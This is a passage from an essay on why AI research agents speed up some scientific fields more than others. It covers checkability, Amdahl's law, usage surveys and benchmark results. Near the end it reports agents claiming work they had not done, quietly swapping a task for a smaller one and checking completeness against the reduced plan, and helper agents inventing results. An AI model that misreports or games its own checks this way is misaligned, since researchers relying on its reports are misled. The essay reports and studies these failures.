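Besides easy checks, mathematics and programming have the advantages of an enormous written record and no need for a laboratory. Google DeepMind attributes agents' skill at writing code to both the amount of training data and the automatic checks. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes could also read a stored copy of the internet. We can't separate the effects of these causes from the autumn's results alone.

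Board games come closer to isolating the effect of a check. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than the strongest existing programs. It learned only by playing against itself, without any human games to study, but the rules let it determine reliably who had won. A perfect check can evidently make up for having no written record, at least in a small world with fixed rules.

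Philosophy offers the opposite comparison, because it has plenty of text but no laboratory and no reliable check. If checkability matters, agents should do much worse there than in mathematics, and they don't seem to have produced anything in philosophy comparable to the proof of VP ≠ VNP. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an agent did solve an old philosophical problem, philosophers might argue for decades about whether it had. A survey of famous AI discoveries will therefore exaggerate the lead of checkable fields, since success is harder to notice where results are hard to check.

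Easy checking also doesn't make every problem easy to solve. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer needs to check only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that computers can't quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check.

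Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about how soon anyone will prove that P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Agents had just proved that the matrix exponent is above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He points out that VP ≠ VNP concerns methods limited to addition and multiplication, and gives no technique for handling everything else a computer can do. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, and he sees no good approach. A reader replied under his post that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he has been too pessimistic before. In 2022 he didn't imagine that AI would be finding proofs within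 five years.

A formal proof of P ≠ NP would be no harder in principle for Lean to check than the proof of VP ≠ VNP, so checkability can't settle this disagreement. The answer depends on *p*, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A perfect check will recognize a correct proof, but someone or something still has to have the idea for it. If *p* is one in a billion, 5,000 attempts have a 0.0005% chance of including a correct proof, and reaching 99% would take about 4.6 billion attempts. If the proof needs an idea that current agents never produce, no number of attempts is enough. Better training can raise *p*, and agents can work up to a hard problem through easier ones, as they did with Navier–Stokes.

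### Making other fields easier to check

Weather forecasting shows that a field can have fast, reliable checks without proofs. Forecasters commit themselves to a number in advance, instruments record what happens, and everyone can use the same scoring rule. One common rule, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of five days, and it rains on four of them:

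score = (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) ÷ 5 = 0.16

Weather forecasts can be scored against what happens. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Every weather station records a new outcome each day, so researchers soon learn whether a change to a model helped. They can learn even faster from the archives, by training a model on some years and testing it on others. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of weather records, had beaten the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures compared. GraphCast isn't a research agent, but an agent trying to improve such models could test every idea against weather records.

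Other fields could only partly copy this. Economists could register forecasts and score them, but national output figures arrive quarterly rather than daily. The salt-marsh ecologist gets one growing season a year, and a projection of sea level in 2080 can't be fully scored for decades. In parts of alignment research, waiting to see whether a system misbehaves might be dangerous. A good forecast score also doesn't prove that the forecaster understands anything, since a model can predict rain well for reasons nobody can state.

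A field with slow outcomes can use a faster, less reliable check first. Google DeepMind treats AlphaEvolve's best-scoring materials as candidates for testing, because somebody still has to make and measure them. In the earlier example, the single reviewer accepted about 254 of 5,000 answers, and almost all of those were wrong. The reviewer would be far too unreliable to settle which answers are right, but would still be useful for choosing which ones to test. A laboratory that tested only those 254 would find four or five of the five right answers with about a twentieth of the tests. If each test took a month and the laboratory could run ten at a time, it would need about two years instead of more than forty.

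## The case that a field moves at the pace of its slowest step

Two years is still a long wait, especially if the agents took only a day to produce the 5,000 answers. On the last of the four views, waits like this determine how much a field speeds up. An agent may read, code and write a hundred times faster than a person, but a project that spends most of its time growing plants or following patients will finish only a little sooner. Fields would then speed up unevenly even if agents were equally good at the desk work in all of them.

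### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about machines in 1967. Designers hoped to make programs run faster by sharing the work among many processors. Amdahl pointed out that some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors don't help with those. The formula that now bears his name gives the overall speed-up *S* when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

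S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The part in brackets is the time the work takes now, as a fraction of the time it used to take. The share that AI doesn't touch, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the rest shrinks to p/s.

Take two research projects that each last ten months without AI. A linguist spends one month recording speakers and nine months at a computer. A plant biologist spends six months in a greenhouse and four at a computer. If agents do the computer work ten times as fast, the linguist finishes in 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 months, a speed-up of 5.3. The biologist finishes in 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 months, a speed-up of about 1.6. Here is what happens as agents get faster:

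| Speed of the computer work, relative to before | Linguist's speed-up (p = 0.9) | Biologist's speed-up (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 1.7 |

Better agents widen the gap between the two projects' speed-ups. When the computer work is twice as fast, the linguist's speed-up is about one and a half times the biologist's, and as computer time approaches zero, it approaches six times the biologist's. The biologist also has little reason to wait for better agents, since going from tenfold to unlimited speed would save her less than two weeks. Halving the greenhouse work at tenfold agent speed would let her finish in 3.4 months, a speed-up of 2.9, which better agents alone could not achieve.

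### When the mix of work can change

Amdahl's formula assumes that each discovery takes the same mix of work as before. Laboratories can respond in at least two ways, and people sometimes cite both as reasons to expect a larger speedup than the formula allows.

One response is to move people to the slow step. Imagine a laboratory of ten, in which six people run experiments and four analyse the results, and each group just keeps up with the other. Agents then make the analysis ten times faster. If the analysts keep analysing, the laboratory produces nothing extra, because the experimenters were already working as fast as they could. If the analysts can retrain, the best split is about 9.4 people on experiments and 0.6 on analysis, and output rises to about 1.6 times its previous level (9.4 ÷ 6), which matches the biologist's figure. A laboratory whose staff can't switch will fall short of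 the speed-up that the formula predicts. Adding people also doesn't make a plant flower sooner, although it does let the laboratory grow more plants at once.

A laboratory can go faster than the formula allows only if each discovery takes less slow work, and choosing experiments better is one way to achieve that. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes work on minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target, as many medicines do. Between 22% and 35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A laboratory that used to test seven to ten designs for each success would now test about three to five. But the laboratory tests still took weeks. Since a laboratory can test many designs at once, a better hit rate saves more money and material than time.

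The difference between doing each test faster and getting more out of each test matters most in medicine. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If agents made everything before the trials instant, development would be about 1.7 times as fast. But about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs. The field would then move about twice as fast, but only after the first of the better candidates had spent six years in trials.

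### Where scientists use Claude

How much this matters depends on how much of each field's work agents can take over. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, combined records of how scientists use its models with a survey and an economic model. Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains the method. A language model searched sessions from personal accounts between 2 August and 30 September 2026 and found 207,049 that involved core research work, 128,914 on Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 on its coding tool, Claude Code. The model then matched each session to a field and a task in SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields.

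To protect privacy, the researchers kept only these labels, which are sometimes wrong. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. The main correlations barely changed when the researchers limited the analysis to sessions the classifier was confident about, so the broad patterns are probably reliable, though figures for single tasks may not be.

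Large fields naturally had many sessions. On Claude's general interfaces, computer science had the largest share at 11.9%, followed by engineering and medicine. Relative to their numbers, mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and social scientists used Claude a lot, while chemists and medical researchers used it little. The differences were much larger on Claude Code. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the sessions, and AI and machine learning specialists make up 1.2% but accounted for 15.2%.

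Computational biology, computational linguistics and computational neuroscience also stood out as heavy users, though these figures only measure adoption. A computational biologist and a bench biologist may study the same cells and read the same journals. The main difference is how much of their work happens on a computer, which is *p* in Amdahl's formula.

The report also compared the use of Claude with the time researchers spend on different kinds of work:

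| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to their results, followed by gathering data. These are the only two activities in the table that take up a larger share of scientists' time than of their Claude use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists several of Anthropic's explanations. Gathering data is often physical. People may have ideas in the middle of a session that the classifier labels as analysis. Some scientists prefer to come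 up with their own ideas, or think current AI is bad at generating them.

Usage also seems to depend on the product. In Claude Science, a tool Anthropic released for researchers in June, 8% of sessions were about ideas and hypotheses, slightly more than the share of time scientists spend on them. So the low figures elsewhere don't show that models can't help at this stage. The gap in data gathering is harder to close with a better product, at least where the work involves taking blood samples or running a chromatography column.

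### Which tasks suit AI

Anthropic also ranked the tasks in the catalogue by how well AI could do them. A language model judged which task in each pair AI would handle better, and the researchers combined these judgments using a method like the one for rating chess players. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, appeared on Claude about twice as often as the time people spend on them would predict, and on Claude Code about four times as often. Hardly anyone used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying mixtures and doing field surveys.

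新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the ratings correlated most strongly (0.78) with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that pass a check. Ratings also tended to be higher for purely mental work (0.69) and lower for physical work (−0.57).

The first of these correlations supports the view that progress follows what can be checked, though the main lesson of the study it comes from is about slow steps. It is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.78 would normally be, because language models helped build SciNet, including its estimates of how well each task suits reinforcement learning, and a language model also produced the capability ratings. Part of the correlation may just reflect a widespread belief, repeated in the models' training data, that AI does best where answers are easy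 to check. The usage figures are better evidence because they record what scientists chose to do.

### Three scenarios for scientific output

The last part of Anthropic's study estimates how much more science each field could produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) stresses that these estimates come from a model and that nobody has observed such gains. They are scenarios based on assumptions about costs and abilities, and Anthropic doesn't present them as forecasts.

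In the most cautious scenario, AI stays as capable as it is now but every scientist uses it fully. It then takes over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. Under the model's assumptions, a researcher costs $95 an hour, while an agent costs $30 an hour and does an hour of human work in 0.2 hours. So $6 of computing replaces $95 of labour, making the automated work about 16 times cheaper.

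Amdahl's formula nearly reproduces the results. With *s* at 16, automating 27% of the hours gives a speed-up of 1.3, and automating 52% gives 2.0. The model's figures range from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics, with anthropology at 1.36, chemistry at 1.41 and computer science at 1.96. The highest is only one and a half times the lowest, so in this scenario science speeds up modestly and fairly evenly.

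The fields move apart as AI gets better. Another scenario automates 75% of all non-physical work, and the most extreme one automates all of it:

| Field | Present ability, full adoption | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

In chemistry, biomedicine, materials science and agriculture, physical tasks take about 38% to 41% of research hours, while in most other fields they take about 4%. Under full automation, the fastest fields would produce 15 to 16 times as much as before, and the laboratory sciences would produce three to four times as much. The highest speed-up would therefore be roughly four to five times the lowest.

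The arts move the furthest between scenarios. They come last in the present-ability scenario, behind chemistry, even though they involve little physical work, because so much depends on interpretation, which AI models do less well and which is hard to train by reward. In the scenario that assumes AI can do all such work, the arts join statistics at 15 to 16. So the slowest step can't fully explain which fields gain most at present. It becomes the main explanation only if agents overcome the obstacles that the other views emphasise, and a scenario that assumes they do can't show that they will.

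Of the scientists surveyed, 38% thought AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to by 2030. About 40% expected AI to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would.

Some of the model's assumptions favour AI and others do not. Applying Amdahl's formula strictly, with 40% of the work physical and the rest 16 times cheaper, gives the laboratory sciences a gain of only 2.3 times. The reported gain of three to four times is higher, presumably because the model allows researchers to shift towards the cheaper kinds of work, for example by running more analysis on each batch of data. It is unclear whether they can shift as much as the model implies. The model also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials, and including it would reduce the gain in fields that need a lot of them. Nor does the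 model fully account for the quality of the hypotheses.

The model's ceiling of 16 also measures how much more research the same budget would buy, not how much sooner results would arrive. If agents cost half as much, the ceiling would double. A seedling that takes six months to mature may need only a few hours of anyone's attention, so a model based on working hours can leave out most of the wait. Ecology, medicine and other fields with long waits could therefore speed up by less than their share of physical labour suggests.

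SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work outside research, all of which Anthropic's comparison of tasks excludes. If AI took over a third of that work and scientists spent the freed time on research, they would have nearly 1.6 times as many hours for it. That is a larger gain than chemistry gets in the present-ability scenario, and it would help every field whose researchers teach.

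### Seven hours a week

Google's study *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Someone working a 40-hour week would now finish in about 33 hours what used to take 40, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no obvious reason to think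 people have become better at judging how much time they save.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. We should expect this if AI speeds up everything before the experiment and little after it. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, so the figures for scientists as a whole could be lower.

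The specialised models in the inventory cover many disciplines, including protein structures, new materials and the weather. Scientists in the survey used such models about as much as they used coding assistants. They used general models like Gemini for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised ones to make predictions, generate data or classify things. So AI reaches almost every part of science to some extent, but that doesn't mean all fields benefit equally. Codreanu told Hall that fields differ a lot because some results take much longer to check than others.

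OpenAI's study covers fewer fields but follows identified academics. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. They compared seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, whereas data analysis was the largest category in Anthropic's study. The two studies cover different products and use different categories, and counting messages gives more weight to long conversations, so the disagreement doesn't show much.

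In the OpenAI study, scientists looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or assess it. They came back to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. This suggests that humans do the largest share of the work in the hardest parts, where the slow steps are likely to remain. Even so, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. Liao and colleagues themselves note that faster tasks may do little for progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

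### More drafts, but no more journal submissions

The social sciences are a useful test because much of their quantitative work needs no laboratory, so physical work can't be the obstacle. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. While 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but 6% in public health and communication and 4% in education. The survey preceded most of this year's advances, so these figures have probably risen.

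The researchers who used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more projects, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Perhaps they had not had the agents long enough to finish anything. Or agents may speed up a first draft but do little for the months of checks and revisions that follow, which would make those months the slow step. We can't tell which from the survey, and early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment on the same question, which should give a clearer answer.

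Most respondents doubted that more papers would mean better science. On ten-point scales, 70% were more optimistic about AI's effect on the production of publishable papers than about its effect on their field.

### Could AI slow a field down?

The largest study of this gap supports their doubts to some extent. Qianyue Hao and co-authors' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) used a language model to find which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But the papers that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists who followed up on them engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao and co-authors suggest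 that AI draws people towards subjects that already have a lot of data.

The 5% narrowing is small compared with the tripling of papers, and most of the AI in these papers is older machine learning rather than research agents. AI may also not have caused all of the tripling, since well-funded and ambitious scientists are more likely to adopt new methods and would probably publish more anyway. But the narrowing fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents' ideas cluster near the existing literature.

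The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, arguing that AI might slow scientific progress. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most measures progress has been steady or has even slowed. So producing papers was probably not what held science back. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI tools that help scientists write more papers to extra lanes on a motorway where a toll booth is causing the queue.

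Producing papers faster wouldn't normally slow a field down, but it could if the extra papers crowd out important ones in review. In an invented example, a field produces 100 papers a month, 20 of them important, and its reviewers can read all 100. AI then triples the number of papers to 300, but only 30 are important, because the extra ones are mostly easy variations. If reviewers still read 100 and can't tell in advance which are worth reading, they will find about 10 important papers a month instead of 20, even though the field is producing more of them.

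Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI could hold back scientific understanding. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth could keep improving their predictions by adding small circles to their model. A powerful tool for fitting data might have made that model work well enough to delay a better one. Scientists also often make mistakes with AI methods they don't fully understand. In earlier work, Kapoor and Narayanan found that one type of error, in which information about the answers leaks into a model's training data, had affected 294 papers in 17 fields.

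The argument is strongest where readers have to judge each paper by hand. It now looks weaker in mathematics, where proof checkers can do part of that work and the autumn's results were clearly progress. Agents can also help with reviewing. In the invented example, a reviewing agent that picked out a third of the papers and kept 25 of the 30 important ones would leave the field better off than before AI. That requires agents to recognise important work, and specialists were unimpressed by Claude's first results in ecology and genetics, which is a reason to doubt that agents can. A field could therefore slow down if agents got better at writing papers much sooner than they got better at judging them.

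### Laboratories that run all night

The argument so far treats physical work as fixed, but engineers are trying to automate it too. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, reports that the aim is to hand researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks to robots. If that works, the biggest gap in Anthropic's scenarios could shrink or disappear.

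At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens, and scan the products with X-rays to look for better battery materials and other compounds. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiment. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work stops, and a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem remotely.

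A materials project might take ten months, with six at the bench and four at a computer. If agents do the computer work ten times faster and robots do the bench work a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 months, a speed-up of about 22. But if people spent one of the six bench months checking what they had made, and robots can't do those checks, the project takes about 1.45 months. The speed-up falls to about 7, and the checks take up most of the remaining time.

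In 2023 the team at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. People took much longer to establish what the samples were than the robots had taken to make them.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automation so far mostly works for certain kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. The equipment can also be prohibitively expensive. These limits may be temporary, since costs should fall and robots should improve. Within a few years, a field that mixes powders could become more like computer science in how easily its experiments can be automated.

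Robots can't shorten an experiment when the question itself requires waiting. A study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes as long as the mice live, usually two or three years. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a chemical in the blood that predicts how long a mouse will live. But first someone has to show that the chemical predicts lifespan even in mice that have taken the drug, and that study has to follow mice until they die. Old blood samples from mice whose lifespans are already on record could save much of that time, if a laboratory kept them.

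## Do agents carry research skill from one field to another?

Waiting for mice to grow old would slow down any researcher, so delays of that kind can't tell us whether agents are equally good at research in different fields. Several studies from 2026 left the delays out by testing agents only on work that happens on a computer. The four views lead to different expectations about the results:

| View | Scores across fields, when a program marks the work | Open-ended work in a field agents know well | Effect of training in mathematics on other fields |
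|---|---|---|---|
| Research is one general skill | Similar | Similar to other fields | Clear improvement |
| Each field has its own unwritten knowledge | Different | Better than in other fields | Little improvement |
| Progress follows what can be checked | Similar | Much worse than work a program can mark | Little improvement |
| A field moves at the pace of its slowest step | Similar, since nobody waits for a laboratory | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

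These predictions are imprecise because nobody published numbers in advance. The general-skill view also implies that a model that outperforms other models in one field should usually outperform them in others.

### Ninety problems from published papers

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could match published results in six scientific domains. The team started with about 5,500 papers from ten Nature-family journals and selected those that applied machine learning to a scientific problem, claimed the best result so far, and used public data and a measure of quality that a program could calculate. This excluded laboratory work and pure theory. About 200 papers qualified, and 90 remained after the team built the tasks and dropped the faulty ones.

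Each agent received the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method. It had four hours, usually one graphics processor, and no web search. It could submit answers repeatedly and see how they compared with the published result:

gap = (agent's result − published result) ÷ published result

If a paper reported an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent reached 0.84, the relative gap is +0.05. The sign flips for measures where lower is better. An agent matched the paper if its gap was zero or more, and clearly beat it if the gap was above 0.1.

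The best of twelve agents, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8%. The comparison between domains covers ten of the agents:

| Domain | Tasks | Matched, median of ten agents | Matched, Opus 4.7 | Clearly beaten, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 56.2% | 12.5% |
| Cellular omics (large-scale cell data) | 31 | 35.5% | 54.8% | 22.6% |
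| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 21.4% | 7.1% |

All ten agents found roughly the same domains hard. The usual measure of such agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which for six domains is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 210

GPT-5.5's ranking, for example, differed from the median ranking by two swapped neighbouring pairs, so four domains were each one place out. Its correlation with the median ranking is therefore 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The ten agents' correlations ranged from 0.71 to 1.00.

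The agreement across agents suggests that the differences between domains come from the tasks rather than one model's quirks. Slow laboratory work can't explain the differences, because every task was a coding task. Nor can differences in how easily results can be checked explain much, since a program marked everything. But the agents all attempted the same 90 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the domains differ in difficulty. If several papers in one domain had set an easy standard, every agent would have met it, and the rankings would still have agreed.

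Some of the groups are also very small, and three successes in five tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The ranking of domains also depends on the standard used. Relational reasoning comes first for matching the published result but last for clearly beating it, since no agent clearly beat any of its five papers. Opus 4.7's success rates in five of the six domains lie between 45.5% and 60.0%, so the differences between domains may shrink as agents improve. That prediction calls for caution, because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good overall and matched only 18.2% of the molecular design papers.

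The agents' methods are some evidence that they lack field knowledge. About 83% of their successes came from general engineering, most often from turning the scientific problem into a standard prediction task. Only 8% came from alternative methods based on scientific reasoning. The most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong method (45%), while misunderstanding the task accounted for only 3%.

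However, being told the right method didn't help much. To check the tasks, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to follow them. It came within 5% of the published result, or did better, on 30 tasks. Without the papers, it had fully matched the result on 33. Some of the original methods probably needed more than four hours of computing, and a paper may leave out know-how that its method depends on.

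### Eight kinds of biology

In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) looked for differences within the life sciences. They gave eight models 203 tasks in eight areas, from disease genetics to protein stability. Some tasks require judging whether a dataset is sound, some require an analysis that may contain a trap, and others require a hypothesis that fits a file of evidence.

In one of the traps, the agent has to find the parts of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting looks for narrow regions, but this mark covers broad ones. The program runs normally and returns a list that looks complete, but it has split up the broad regions and underestimated the total. Matching the setting to the mark is the sort of convention that PRAXIS supplied to coding agents.

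Models earned perfect scores on 60.8% of the data checks, 34.2% of the analyses and 0.6% of the hypothesis tasks. To see whether the same models did best in every area, Huang and colleagues ranked them separately in each one and measured the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. With eight areas, the average correlation between two areas' rankings is:

average correlation = (8W − 1) ÷ 7

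For the amount of text and code that models produced, *W* was between 0.89 and 0.95, an average correlation of about 0.9. A model that produced a lot in one area did so in all of them. For measures of how well models judged evidence, *W* ranged from 0.09 to 0.57, which corresponds to average correlations from roughly zero to 0.5. The lowest values partly reflect small samples. For example, each model was tested for false alarms on only eight sound datasets. Even at the highest value, good judgement in one area only moderately predicted good judgement in another.

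The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 100 on data checks for proteins and 3.5 on analyses of gene-editing screens. Scores also differed widely within statistical genetics, where models averaged 77.4 for locating stretches of DNA linked to a disease and 32.8 for linking predicted gene activity to a disease. If skill is this specific, "genetics" may be a little like Kim's jade, a single name for different things, and an agent's score on a genetics test would depend heavily on which analyses the test included.

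Some weaknesses were more general and could occur even in a model that knew the biology. In 126 of the 425 analyses where the model fully recognised the trap, it lost half the credit for its conclusion because it didn't properly account for the problem. Models also rejected or raised unfounded doubts about sound data in 45 of 64 cases. A small extension to physics gave similar averages for data checks and hypotheses, but lower ones for analysis.

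### Research without a running score

In NatureBench, agents could see a number showing how close they were to the published result, but scientists usually have no such number. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and agents could do all the work in code. About half of the follow-ups were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent had to work out which experiments would answer the question.

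Nine agents each attempted every follow-up, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. A submission had to be honest, complete, and good enough to meet conditions that the scientist had set and the agent could read. None of the 135 submissions met all three requirements. Of these, 114 failed the honesty requirement, and in 68 of those the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done.

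The zero makes agents look worse than they are, because a submission failed if it missed a single item. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, passed about 84% of the items on completeness and scientific quality. If a follow-up had 20 such items and they were independent, Astra would pass all of them only about 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items on scientific quality, Astra passed on 4 of its 15 papers. Astra also judged the submissions, which may have favoured it.

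Because every score was zero, the scores can't show which fields are harder, but the records of the runs show how agents failed. Lee and colleagues read 64 of these records. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed a shortfall and carried on, and in 21 it quietly replaced the task with a smaller one. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then checked for completeness against the schedule instead of the plan, so the check counted 41 out of 41 runs as complete even though four planned runs were missing.

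In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis from 800 runs on 100 tasks in seven scientific domains. The same kinds of failure appeared with all eight combinations of model and software they tested. They trace most of these failures to one weakness: agents don't reliably check what they wrote against what they found and then revise it.

### Failures in AI's home field

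AI research is a good place to test whether missing field knowledge causes these failures. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about it, the experiments run on computers, and the people who train the models are experts in it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

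They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without trouble, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors found their opening hypotheses sensible. But when those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and settled for weaker claims. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and committed itself after five. Automatic reviews pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

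A second attempt at the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team had also argued before that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, as they acknowledge. But an older test supports the same conclusion. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rediscover known findings about language models, and even the best scored below 50 out of 100. Most errors came from planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer from coding.

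Poor backtracking and weak responses to criticism therefore occur in AI research as well as in plasma physics. Dishonest reporting appeared less consistently. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in the final drafts, although some helper agents invented results, which the main agent caught.

These failures count against the simplest version of the unwritten-knowledge view, which implies that agents should do well in a field they have read so much about. The agents did lack judgement about when a result is good enough to publish, and a defender of the view could reply that this judgement is collective knowledge, which AI researchers don't write down either.

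By contrast, some of the same researchers ran an earlier experiment in which an agent built and released a phone app on its own. It is much easier to check whether an app works than whether a paper answers its question.

### What scientists think of AI's ideas

The studies so far cover little social science, where results are often hard to check. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 language models each paper's puzzle without its hypotheses and asked for new ones. In all, 6,749 scientists rated the models' hypotheses for their own papers.

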